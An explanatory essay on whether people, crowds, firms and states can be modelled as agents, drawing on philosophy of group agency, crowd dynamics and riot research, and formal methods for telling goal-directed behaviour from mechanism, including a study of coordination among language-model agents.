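# Degrees of agency: modelling people, mobs, firms and states as agents

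## What an agent is, and what it means to be more or less of one

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is a system that has goals and some picture of its surroundings, and that uses this picture to act to achieve its goals. The standard example is an adult human, but people talk in much the same way about cats, robots, companies, crowds and countries. Sometimes they mean it literally, sometimes they mean it as shorthand for the people involved, and often they haven't decided which.

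A person with two job offers takes one, a mob attacks a shop, a firm enters a new market, and a state threatens its neighbour with war. A newspaper could report that the person wanted security, the mob wanted revenge, the firm wanted growth, and the government wanted a disputed port. Each report would describe one actor with one motive, but the actors differ a good deal. The person has one brain. The mob may have no leader, no meetings and no membership list. The firm and the state have budgets, offices and written rules for making decisions, but they also contain thousands of people who disagree with one another.

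A collective is any set of people, whether or not the set is an agent. A group agent is a collective that is itself an agent, with its own goals and representations, and the people in it are its members. Whether a mob, a firm or a state is a group agent or only a collective depends on what it takes to be an agent.

### Goals, representations and the ability to act on them

Much recent work on the question starts from an account by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) states it as three conditions that a system must meet within some environment. It has representational states, which encode how things are. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. And it can act on its environment to get what it wants, based on how it takes things to be. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in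 the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

Pettit illustrates the conditions with a robot from his 2011 book with List. The robot's job is to stand fallen bottles upright. The bottles vary in size, shape, distance and direction, so a single fixed movement would nearly always fail. The robot has to register the details of each scene and adjust its wheels, grip and levers to suit.

A robot of this kind might work in a kitchen, binning whatever falls on the floor. It would have to tell a dropped spoon from a table leg, keep track of where the bin is, and find another route when a chair is in the way. A trapdoor that opened under anything that landed on it could keep the floor just as clean, but it represents nothing and adjusts nothing. If someone moved it a metre to the left, it would go on operating there even if nothing fell on that spot.

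None of the three conditions is about brains or feelings, so List allows for agents with three kinds of "hardware": biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in organised groups.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

In practice, observers ascribe beliefs and goals to firms and people because doing so helps predict their behaviour. An observer can't look inside a firm and find a belief, and the same is more or less true of a person. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, built a theory on this practice. Using the running example of a chess-playing computer, he describes three ways its opponent might try to predict its next move.

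An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's moves from the state of its circuits and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, and it is the only stance that can predict a breakdown, but there are too many variables for any person to calculate. An opponent who takes the design stance ignores the physics, reads the program and assumes that every part does its job, just as a typist expects the bell to ring near the margin. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for this, even for their designers. The opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move for a player with the computer's goals and information under the rules of chess, and expecting the computer to make it. People predict animals in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can say which way it will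 go without having studied mice in mazes.

Such predictions assume that the system is well designed for its goals, and Dennett admits that they are precarious. When one fails, people first revise what they think the system knew or how much it cared about something, and only then question its rationality. This order is sensible for a familiar person but risky for a country, because a modeller who can adjust the country's supposed beliefs after every surprise can make any behaviour look strategic.

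For Dennett, the choice of stance is practical. If ascribing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour, it is an intentional system, and he thinks doubts about whether it "really" has beliefs are misplaced. List disagrees. He holds that meeting the three conditions makes a system an agent, and that successful prediction is good evidence that it meets them.

Dennett allows the intentional stance towards a thermostat, so we can say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it at 65. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that talk of goals should also group together behaviour that a mechanical account would leave unconnected. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and there is probably no physiological feature that all of these share and other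 behaviour lacks. We can identify what they have in common by saying that the animal is looking for food. With the thermostat, one short mechanical explanation covers everything that the explanation in terms of wanting covers.

### Probabilities, utilities and one small choice

Economists give the intentional stance a numerical form. Beliefs become probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent takes each possibility to be. Goals become a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes in which a higher number means a more desired outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over everything that might result from it, of probability times utility:

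EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An expected utility maximiser picks the act with the largest probability-weighted sum of utilities. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order, because they determine which gambles the agent will accept. The zero point and the unit do not matter, so doubling every utility and adding ten would not change the agent's choice.

Suppose the person with the job offers values a civil service post at 60. Her other offer, from a start-up, is worth 100 to her if the company survives and 20 if it folds. She puts the chance of survival at 0.4. The start-up's expected utility is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, so she takes the civil service post. If she had put the chance of survival above 0.5, she would have chosen the start-up.

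Suppose instead that an observer sees her join the start-up but doesn't know her beliefs or desires. She may be optimistic about the company, or she may share the gloomy estimate of 0.4 but care less about security and value the civil service post at only 45. The observer can't tell which from one choice. Dennett makes the same point without the arithmetic when he says that ascriptions of belief and of desire depend on each other. A longer record of choices narrows the possibilities, provided that some single set of probabilities and utilities fits the whole record.

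The firm's decision about the new market has the same form, with high and low demand in place of survival and failure, but it is less clear whose probabilities go into the sum. If the sales director puts the chance of high demand at 0.7 and the finance director at 0.3, a modeller who writes down 0.5 has credited the firm with a belief that neither director holds.

### Three meanings of "more of an agent"

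Someone who calls a firm more of an agent than a mob may mean that describing the firm in terms of goals brings a larger predictive gain. The gain is how much better that description predicts behaviour than the best description without goals. "It wants the room at 65 degrees" predicts a thermostat very well, but so does the wiring, so there is no gain. For the chess computer the gain is enormous, because predicting its moves from the physical or design stance is impractical. The gain therefore depends on what the observer knows and can compute, as Dennett accepts. *A Phylogeny of Agents*, an online essay, gives the example of financial markets, which look like collective intelligence from one viewpoint and like algorithmic chaos from another. Researchers have proposed formal measures of the gain, but these have to fix the rival description before they can produce a number.

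Or the speaker may mean that the firm's choices are more consistent. Suppose a committee prefers Lisbon to Madrid for a new office, Madrid to Paris, and Paris to Lisbon. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign Lisbon a higher number than Madrid, Madrid a higher number than Paris, and Paris a higher number than Lisbon. In this sense, an entity is more of an agent when its choices contain fewer such conflicts, across subjects and over time.

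In *Why People are Atypical Agents* (2002), the philosopher Don Ross argues from the demand for consistency that the prototypes of agency should be simple systems with goals and feedback, such as insects. On his view, people are agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are. People reverse their preferences during their lives, which insects do not seem to do. Someone who takes the safe job at twenty-five and the risky one at forty may fit no single utility function, though each choice was reasonable when she made it.

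A third thing the speaker may mean is range of capacities. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven:

- representing the environment, oneself and the behaviours available
- having goals
- assigning expected values to those behaviours
- selecting and starting one of them
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring it
- learning from the gap between expectation and result
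- doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva has some of the capacities of an agent. It can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle, but it cannot plan. A grain of sand that the current carries along the same path has none of these capacities.

The same things rank differently on these measures. A thermostat almost never contradicts itself, so it scores high on consistency, but it scores nothing on predictive gain and very little on capacities. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a rational, self-interested actor better than any human being does. If he is right, the firm outranks its own employees on consistency, and perhaps also on predictive gain when the question is about prices or market entry. On capacities the order may well reverse. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2018) makes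 a tentative case that group agents lack consciousness, which persons plainly have. Even a mob can score high on predictive gain for a short time. For twenty minutes, "they are after the shop" may predict where it goes better than anything an observer could work out about the individuals in it, but an hour later the mob no longer exists, so its consistency can't be assessed over a longer period.

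### Capacities in separate hands

*Decomposing Agency* (2024), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and co-authors, takes the idea of capacities further by dividing agency into four features. Goals are what the agent is trying to achieve. Implementation capacity is the ability to act in the world, which for a person means hands, legs and money. Situational awareness is an understanding of whatever bears on the goals, and planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that further the goals, given the other three. In a person, all four are in one body and may be entangled. The paper argues that they can also be in separate systems, and that people routinely arrange them this way.

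Someone who consults a therapist or a coach sets their own goals, knows their own situation and carries out the plan, relying on the other person only for planning. A patient who follows a doctor's prescription at home also relies on the doctor to understand the situation. An employee who builds a website to a brief uses local knowledge and skill to pursue a goal somebody else set, for reasons the employee may never learn. An executor acts with nearly full powers on the wishes of a person who has died. The publicly traded firm is a more extreme case. As a legal entity it has a goal, to maximise shareholder value, and it can take formal actions such as appointing a chief executive, but its board does the understanding and planning.

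Of the four cases from the beginning, the mob has plenty of implementation capacity and a rough shared view of the street, but it does hardly any planning. In the state that threatens war, ministers set the aim, intelligence services report on the neighbour, a general staff draws up plans and an army stands ready to carry them out. These parts may each work well but be poorly connected.

Assessing an entity's capacities gives a profile rather than a single number. If one entity has at least as much of every capacity as another, and more of some, it ranks higher however the capacities are weighted, but few interesting comparisons are like that. A firm can usually move more money and keep more records than any one person in it, but the person can ask whether a goal was worth having and drop it. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action*, a paper on how it feels to act inside an institution,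 argues that the goals of large organisations are typically hard for members to reach or revise, and simple in what they value. Ranking two such profiles requires someone to choose weights, which can't be derived from the profiles themselves.

The division into four is provisional, as Cotton-Barratt and co-authors acknowledge. One reader proposed splitting situational awareness into observing and understanding. The same reader doubted how freely the parts can be mixed, since a plan to find out more draws on goals, awareness and action at once. Parts that developed together should then work better than parts from different sources, and the reader thought experience with bureaucracies supported this. One of the essay's writers said a year or so later that it asks many more questions than it answers. Other lists of the components of agency overlap with this one only partly. Fourie (2026), in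 *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites one with goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, and another with autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It can also be unclear where an agent stops. A firm that pays contractors to run its new branch could count as a small agent with money, or as a larger one that includes the contractors.

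### Degrees, a threshold, or individuals only

One response is to treat agency as a matter of degree throughout, with most collectives ranking below persons. Chai and Railton picture each agent as a point in a multidimensional space, and they accept that an organised group of agents can have agency of its own. One attraction of the graded view is that nobody has to decide whether a half-organised riot is an agent. The claim that collectives usually rank below persons is harder to defend in general. They plausibly have a narrower range of capacities, but if List is right about firms, it is doubtful that they are usually less consistent.

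List counts firms, courts, universities and states as group agents. He excludes the pedestrians who happen to be on a street and, less obviously, workers on strike or villagers who together provide some public good. The strikers and villagers act jointly, but for List the agents are still the individuals. A firm whose directors are fighting one another can be a group agent, as long as its overall behaviour makes no sense unless we treat it as one. The philosopher Peter French, whom Fourie discusses, located the difference in a corporation's internal decision structure, meaning its organisation chart and the rules that turn individuals' decisions into a decision of the corporation. List and Pettit require a group agent to act on a single, robustly rational set of attitudes.

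The line between agents and non-agents need not be sharp. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* treats group agency as a threshold concept with fuzzy edges. It includes "perhaps even some mobs", which would be excluded if group agents had to have formal decision rules. A threshold also allows for degrees of agency, just as a country can have an age of majority while its people keep maturing at their own pace.

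Others hold that only individuals are agents and that talk of other agents is shorthand or error. This view dominated for much of the twentieth century. Fourie traces one version to the years after the Second World War, when commentators argued over the guilt of the German people as such, and a writer named Lewis replied that respect for the individual means recognising that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Velasquez later argued that a corporation's acts always originate in its members. He held that persons literally have intentions in their conscious minds, whereas a corporation has them only "as if", by analogy or because a law declares it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* notes that John Searle likewise rejects the idea that "we are running to the shelter" reports an intention of some entity beyond the runners.

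List answers the shorthand view with an argument from science. Social scientists cannot make sense of some collectives without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. So we have a provisional reason to think these collectives are agents.

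The argument depends mostly on its first step, which has to be checked for each collective. If somebody predicted a state's foreign policy better from the careers of its ministers than from any national interest, the case for treating that state as an agent would fail. Velasquez can also grant that "as if" talk predicts well and still deny that anything in the corporation literally intends. That disagreement makes no difference to prediction. Dennett said of the chess computer that the calculation comes out the same whatever one calls the things ascribed to it.

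### What a modeller has to decide

Modelling a firm as one agent requires different variables from modelling its members. For the firm as a whole, the modeller needs to estimate its objective, its beliefs about demand and its costs. To model the members, they need to know who sits on the investment committee, what their bonuses depend on and who owes whom a favour. This second set of information is larger and harder to get, and is worth collecting only if it leads to better predictions.

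Whether a state acts as one agent also matters for deterrence. Suppose that, for the state as a whole, war is worth 30 and backing down is worth 20, and a rival threatens sanctions that would reduce the value of war to 15. A unified state would back down. But suppose the decision lies with a leader who would lose office by backing down, and so values that outcome at only 5. Even if this leader takes full account of the harm from sanctions, they will still prefer war, and the threat will fail. A rival who had modelled the state as one agent would have been confident that the threat would work.

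Bargaining with a group requires someone who can accept terms on its behalf and get its members to keep them. A firm has people with the authority to sign agreements, but a mob may have nobody who can. An offer to such a mob reaches only the people within earshot, and each of them can accept or refuse it. Police who face such a mob do better to try to influence individuals, for instance by leaving them an easy way home.

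The philosophical dispute has direct consequences for blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, as well as any guilty individuals, and penalise it through its assets or its permission to operate. Someone who believes that only individuals act must instead look for fault among the managers who ran the ships, the directors who approved the procedures and the people who designed them. If the blame these individuals deserve adds up to less than the harm seems to call for, that person has to accept the shortfall.

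## Checking whether a crowd or mob acts together or its members only move alike

When a football match ends, forty thousand people get up and walk to the exits. Most of them would have left at the same moment if the rest of the stand had been empty, because the final whistle is a common cause to which each spectator responds separately. From the air, they may still look like one body with one purpose. The crowd could look much the same from there if a few people had smelled smoke and run, and the others had run because they saw them running.

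Anyone who wants to model a collective as one agent first has to check whether its members act together or only move alike. If the members have no effect on one another, nothing organises them in pursuit of a goal. For example, when spectators at a match each react independently to the whistle, a model of one ordinary spectator, plus the time of the whistle, predicts the crowd about as well as any model of the whole crowd could.

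### Taking the interaction out

Some statistics used to detect "emergence" also can't distinguish a group that acts together from one whose members only move alike. They typically test whether something about the group, such as its average position, predicts its own future. Couture (2026), in *Telling coordination from coincidence*, objects that a group can pass such a test even when its members don't interact. The average position of random walkers passes one of these tests, and in Couture's simulations, agents that ignored each other scored higher on it than agents that flocked.

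Couture is an independent researcher, and the paper is a draft manuscript dated October 2026. It proposes comparing a real group with a "no-interaction twin":

1. Choose one variable that describes the group. For a school of fish it could be polarisation, which is how closely the fish point the same way.
2. Model each member alone. The model keeps the member's own habits and its responses to every outside cause on record, and leaves out every effect of the other members. These separate models together make up the twin.
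3. Forecast the group variable a moment ahead from the twin. Make a second forecast from the real group's own past and the same recorded causes.
4. Check both forecasts against what the real group did next.

The interaction share, S, is the fraction of the twin's error that the second forecast removes:

S = 1 − E[(φ − G)²] / E[(φ − G⁰)²]

Here φ is the actual value of the group variable, G is the forecast from the group's own past, G⁰ is the twin's forecast, and E is an average over many forecasts. If the squared error averages 10 for G⁰ and 3 for G, the share is 0.7. A share of zero means the group's past adds nothing to what the separate models predict. On real recordings the twin has an unfair advantage, because it uses the state of every member. Couture therefore converts the twin's forecast into one based on group-level information before scoring it.

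The second step is the hardest because a fish's recorded path already contains the influence of its neighbours. A model fitted naively to that path absorbs some of the interaction it is supposed to leave out. In simulations where Couture knew the true share, this mistake inflated the estimate by 0.07 to 0.80. Writing the effect of neighbours into the model and then setting it to zero worked better. For the fish, the twin kept only how each one avoids walls, persists in a turn and changes speed.

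Couture applied the method to seventeen recordings of two species, in groups of 8 to 100 fish. The adult fish scored 0.72 to 0.91 and the young zebrafish 0.54 to 0.77. As a control, Couture shifted each fish's record in time by a different amount, which produced virtual groups whose members had swum in the same tank but not in response to one another. These groups scored between −0.10 and 0.07.

Couture reanalysed two other teams' recordings of fish whose interaction had been physically reduced. Zebrafish cannot see infrared light, so pairs and threes filmed under it could not see each other. The share for threes fell from 0.089 to 0.001, and for pairs from 0.023 to about zero. These figures are for a different group variable, so they can't be compared with those for the schools. A similar test on schools of about fifty fish failed because neighbours went on coordinating in the dark. For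 pigeons, Couture could not build a model that stayed together as a flock when simulated, and so claims no result. Of the 492 predictions Couture registered in advance across the whole project, 342 held. The method seems to need considerable adjustment for each kind of group.

Individuals can still matter when the share is high. In the eight-fish schools, adding details of individual fish cut the error in forecasting the school's next turn by 6 to 21 per cent. Most of that information came from fast fish at the front.

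### The whistle nobody recorded

For a simple case there is a shortcut. Suppose the members are interchangeable, their movements add up to the group variable, and each forecast looks back one step. Let m be the correlation between a member's state now and its state one step later, and let g be the same correlation for the group as a whole. Then

S = (g − m)² / (1 − 2gm + m²)

With m = 0.5 and g = 0.9, the share is 0.16 / 0.35, or about 0.46. The group's movement persists longer than its members' own habits would explain. If g and m are equal, the share is zero, however alike the members look.

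The method's main limit is that its formula contains only g and m, so two mechanisms that produce the same pair of numbers get the same share, even if one is contact between members and the other is an unrecorded outside influence. In Couture's simulated networks of neurons, realistic coupling between cells produced shares of 0.01 to 0.05. An unrecorded shared input produced a share of about 0.35 without any coupling, and the share fell to zero once the input was recorded. Similarly, an analyst who left the final whistle out of the stadium data could conclude that leaving is contagious. Reanalysing the same recording won't fix this. Someone has to record the missing cause or, as with the fish in the dark, switch the interaction off.

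None of Couture's recordings is of a human crowd, and a riot would be a very hard case. It happens once, provides only a few hours of data, and is full of common causes such as nightfall, a police advance or a message on everyone's phone. Couture had to discard a five-year record of share prices because the time-shifted controls still scored about 0.5. Even five years was too short for the shifts to break up the episodes that all the shares had gone through together.

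### Information that members carry only jointly

Another statistical approach is to look for synergy, which is information that several members carry jointly and none carries alone. For example, suppose a landing light has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on whenever the switches are in different positions. You can work out whether the light is on if you know both positions, but knowing only one doesn't help.

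In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of language models. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not communicate, see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings between too high and too low, so at least one agent has to change its number by less than the others. Human groups solve the game by settling into complementary roles.

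Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, with a job and a personality. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement it. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

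The synergy results depend on the measure. One test checked whether the group's total error predicted its own next value better than the individual agents' guesses did. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed at the 0.05 level, no more than chance would produce, though the pooled results were strongly significant in every condition. On a test of pairs of agents, 37 per cent of plain groups, 44 per cent of persona groups and 18 per cent of groups told to think about others passed. A third measure was how much any three agents together revealed about the group's next error, and only the groups told to think about others scored above zero. Pairs alone provided nearly all of that information, so Riedl attributes the steadiness of these groups to agents aligning with the common total.

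Riedl checked the results by swapping guesses among agents within a round, which removes any lasting roles, and by rearranging the rounds, which breaks the link between one agent's guesses and another's later ones. Riedl also subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that mechanically halve the range and ignore everyone else. With guesses sorted into three sizes and this baseline removed, only the third condition still showed synergy between pairs (p = 0.025). When Riedl removed a steady time trend instead, the first two conditions showed synergy and the third clearly did not (p = 0.991). So the instruction changed how the agents coordinated, but how much synergy any one condition had is less certain. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better.

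### Interaction without a goal

A group can pass every one of these tests and still have no goal. The agents in Riedl's game had one because Riedl wrote it into their instructions. Couture's shares were highest, at 0.97 and above, in simulated magnets, which have no goal, though each atom tends to align with the others. Riedl similarly writes that synergy is a structural feature of how parts relate to a whole and arises in simple processes such as contagion.

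The Mexican wave is a human example. Spectators interact, because they stand up in response to their neighbours. *Crowd behaves as excitable media during Mexican wave* reproduces the wave with models first built for forest fires and for pulses in heart tissue. A spectator jumps up, sits down and rests, much as a tree catches fire from its neighbours, burns and can't burn again for a while. A model of the wave doesn't need to include the spectators' enjoyment.

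More than 5,000 people squeeze into a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide to wait for the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, the physicists Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed this crowd from balconies in four different years. About half an hour before the opening, as the density passed four people per square metre, groups of several hundred people, which can weigh more than ten tonnes, began to drift in loops that each took about 18 seconds.

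No sound or signal set the rhythm of the crowd's circling, which was far slower than any movement of a single body. After the opening, a security team split the crowd in two, and each half circled faster, so the rhythm depended on the width of the space. That is hard to explain by a common cause acting on each person separately. The groups went clockwise as often as anticlockwise.

Gu and colleagues describe the motion with an equation of the kind used for a weight on a spring:

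rate of change of v = −γv + p − ku

The crowd's velocity is v and its displacement is u. The term −γv is ordinary drag, −ku is the push back from walls and packed bodies, and p is the force people produce with their feet. A second equation makes p line up with the flow, which strengthens any movement, but also makes p swing away as people resist being carried along. Above a certain threshold, the velocity keeps turning toward p while p keeps turning away, so the crowd moves in circles. What people were thinking affects the model only through p, and no term represents a destination. The people in the square were trying to protect themselves from the crowd.

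The same loops appear in footage from the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, recorded shortly before the crush, when there were about eight people per square metre. Gu and colleagues suggest using the rhythm as an alarm, since it can be detected while people are still moving by less than a body's width. Field studies like this are rare, partly because data from dense crowds are hard to collect, as *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) notes. A simulation has since produced similar loops, each lasting about 12 seconds, from little more than the coupling between people's legs and bodies (*When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026)).

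A few seconds before the opening, everyone in the square stops and raises a red handkerchief. Their bodies are still pressed together, but the equations for drag and springs do not predict this. Most of the crowd are locals who know the custom and are waiting for noon, so a common cause, the approach of noon, and its meaning to them explain what they do.

### From the crowd mind to shared identity

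The French writer Gustave Le Bon gave the classic account of mobs in 1895. He argued that people in a crowd lose their separate judgement to a single crowd mind, which is impulsive and open to almost any suggestion. If he were right, a mob would be a crude agent, far more unified than a swaying crowd. It would also attack more or less whatever was in front of it, and its members would not disagree about what goes too far.

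The psychologist Stephen Reicher studied the riot of April 1980 in St Pauls, a district of Bristol, which began after police raided a café. In 1984, Reicher reported that the crowd attacked the police and a limited set of buildings but mostly left homes alone. It drove the police out of the district but did not pursue them further. When someone threw a stone at a bus, others disapproved. Reicher argued that people in a crowd come to think of themselves as members of a group, here the people of St Pauls, and take from that identity a sense of who the opponent is and what is acceptable. Later studies examined how such identities change during an event. *The Battle of Westminster* covers a student demonstration in 1988, and *Crowds context and identity* covers the "poll tax riot".

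The most fully reconstructed case is the first of the 2011 English riots, in the London borough of Haringey. In *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"*, Stott, Ball and colleagues built a timeline from about 200 items of evidence, including sixty videos and police crime records, and compared it with interviews with 41 participants. The riot began on 6 August as a protest outside Tottenham police station over the death of Mark Duggan, whom police had shot two days earlier. The Duggan family's group broke off talks with the police at about 20:20, and almost immediately people pushed a police car into the road and set it alight. About an hour later, officers knocked a young woman to the ground, and a group of protesters charged the police line.

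For hours the violence on the High Road was almost exclusively against the police. When small groups of youths tried to rob a takeaway and an amusement arcade, others in the crowd stepped in and told nearby businesses to close. People later set fire to a neighbourhood police station, council offices and a jobcentre, out of many possible buildings, but also to a carpet store. Somebody burned a bus after warning the passengers to get off, according to one interviewee. Nineteen of the 41 interviewees objected to attacks of this kind, while 26 approved of the attacks on the police and none condemned them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the crowd acted as a single suggestible mind.

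The limits did not hold everywhere. In nearby Wood Green, a small group pushed a cyclist off his bicycle and assaulted him. Rioters elsewhere beat up journalists. The interviews took place up to three months later, and people may have remembered their reasons as better than they were at the time. The evidence about what rioters targeted is stronger because it doesn't depend on memory.

Selective targets do not by themselves prove interaction. Twenty-seven of the interviewees said that police habitually stopped and searched them or people like them without good reason. Hundreds of people who each resented this could have attacked the same targets without influencing one another, much as the football fans head for the same exits. How people acted towards each other is better evidence of interaction. They passed bricks forward and stopped robberies, and one man took charge of building barricades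 and told others to stay together. Young people from rival postcodes, who would normally have avoided that street for fear of each other, fought on the same side. Each success against the police also made the next step look possible, which Stott and colleagues describe as a feedback loop.

The loop led the crowd away from its first target. By 02:00 several hundred people were looting a retail park half a mile away, and phone messages and pictures were drawing in others who had taken no part in the fighting. One interviewee, who had come to confront the police, watched people with other motives go "their separate ways". At 03:00 a police advance split those who remained. Some withdrew towards the shops in Wood Green and others went north to continue the fight.

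Recent riots have been no more uniform. In the summer of 2024, England had about 29 outbreaks of disorder in 27 towns and cities within seven days, according to an early version of a study by Drury and co-researchers. *Understanding the 2024 summer riots in the UK* (Drury, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them. These were collective attacks on mosques and on housing for asylum seekers, so the attackers again chose their targets selectively. The attackers were white but otherwise a mixed group. At least four parties were involved, including the police and counter-protesters, and a headline about "the mob" would treat several of them as one.

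### Which mobs need which model

A crowd confined at more than about four people per square metre needs a physical model, whatever the people in it want. An angry crowd packed that tightly would presumably sway like a festive one, since the equations include no term for mood. Stewards should watch density and rhythm and make more room. Appealing to people's intentions would achieve little, because they can't act on them in a moving mass of ten tonnes.

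A shared-identity model predicts more when people have room to choose where to go and whom to attack. The modeller needs to know whom the participants count as "us", who their opponent is, and what they think they can get away with. In Haringey those facts would have helped to predict the truce between postcodes and the move to unguarded shops. The model still treats individuals as the agents. It describes what *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* calls joint action, in which people act together because their attitudes are similar enough. Treating such a crowd as one hostile actor can also help to make it one. *Crowd action as intergroup process* (1998) argues that police often play an important part in escalating the conflict when they see everyone in a crowd as equally dangerous and use indiscriminate tactics.

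Attributing a single goal to a crowd is useful for a short time, while the people present want the same thing and are helping each other get it. From about 21:30 until some time before midnight, "they want the police off the High Road" would have predicted the missiles, the barricades and the direction of the charges without any other information about the people involved. By 02:00, that goal would not have predicted the hundreds of people in the retail park. The police also had nobody to bargain with, because the only people negotiating with them had left at 20:20, before most of the violence began.

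*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) points out that some collectives keep knowledge for longer than any member lives, because members copy it to newcomers. A mob has little time to do this. The last looting in Wood Green ended at about 09:45 the next morning, some thirteen hours after the first car burned, and the aims of the people involved had already changed at least once. That record of choices is too short to support a utility function. A modeller who does give a mob a goal should use it to forecast only the next few minutes, or a few hours at most.

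## Measuring whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a mechanism

A goal chosen afterwards may fit what the Haringey crowd did only because the person choosing it already knew how the night went. For example, someone could claim that the crowd wanted from the start to fight the police until about midnight and then loot a retail park half a mile away, which fits most of what it did.

Anyone can invent a goal that fits the behaviour of any system. An even easier method is to give every outcome the same utility, which makes whatever the system does a best choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who looks at it that it is a rock. So we learn nothing about a firm by finding a utility function that fits its behaviour. A measure of agency has to exclude or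 penalise such empty goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple goals is not enough to infer what an agent wants if we don't know how rational it is. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into acts. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to do so, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But anyone who has that description can turn it into an empty pair at almost no extra length. One empty pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards and produces the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 to each act the agent performs and 0 to every other act.

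Another pair of goal and planning method reverses both parts of the sensible one and is about as short to describe. In it, a profitable firm is trying to lose money and is always wrong about how to do it. More observation doesn't help, since all these pairs predict the same acts. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to assume something about goals or planning that can't be inferred from behaviour. In practice, researchers decide in advance which goals to consider and how an agent would pursue them.

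### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. A "device" description maps inputs to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An "agent" description specifies a goal and derives the actions that would serve it. The device description is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain the curve of its path, which "it wants to reach the ground" leaves unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about the same length. For the Go program AlphaGo, as for Dennett's chess computer, the agent description is far better. This is true even of the part of AlphaGo that chooses moves by reacting to the board without looking ahead.

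Their method turns this comparison into a probability:

1. List the possible devices and give each a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Work out how probable the observed acts would be under each device, and take the weighted average. Call it M_d.
2. Do the same for agents. Each agent has a goal and an error rate ε. It takes a best act for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other act with probability ε. Averaging over goals and error rates gives M_g.
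3. Start with even odds between the two classes and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The averaging penalises choosing a goal in hindsight. A class of a million goals probably contains one that fits the record perfectly, but that goal started with only a small share of the weight, so it adds little to the average.

In the most general version, each extra binary digit in a description halves its weight. A device program can then imitate any agent by including a planner, which adds only a fixed length. Penalising slow programs removes much of this advantage, but it then favours agents too much, because the method does their planning without penalty. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of a goal twice to compensate, though they don't derive this correction from a more basic principle.

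In their tests, they steered a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description assumed that the triangle responded only to its own last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which makes 24 possible situations. The agent description assumed that it wanted one of the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to 1. The odds also favoured the device description when the triangle turned each time it met a wall, which an observer might describe as wanting to avoid walls. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. That figure rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it at all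 was good evidence that the triangle was trying to.

In another run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. If the goal had to stay fixed, the device description was clearly the better predictor. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change occasionally, with a small penalty for each change, and the agent description became overwhelmingly better. A modeller of the Haringey crowd would also need to let the goal change, because the move from the High Road to the shops would otherwise count as a long series of errors.

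The last test used 100 random moves, which the method classified as a device with probability 0.92. Guessing each move with probability one in four would have predicted the path slightly better than either class did. The device class scored high only because it fit the path less poorly than the other class, and the method cannot reject both classes.

### Ten weeks of milk prices

Suppose a supermarket decides each week whether to raise, hold or cut the price of milk. One model has it maximising profit, given its costs and its rivals' prices. The other has it following a habit, such as keeping last week's price unless a supplier's bill changes. Over ten weeks, the goal model gave each decision the supermarket took a probability of 0.9, and the habit model gave each 0.6. The evidence therefore favours the goal by

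(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

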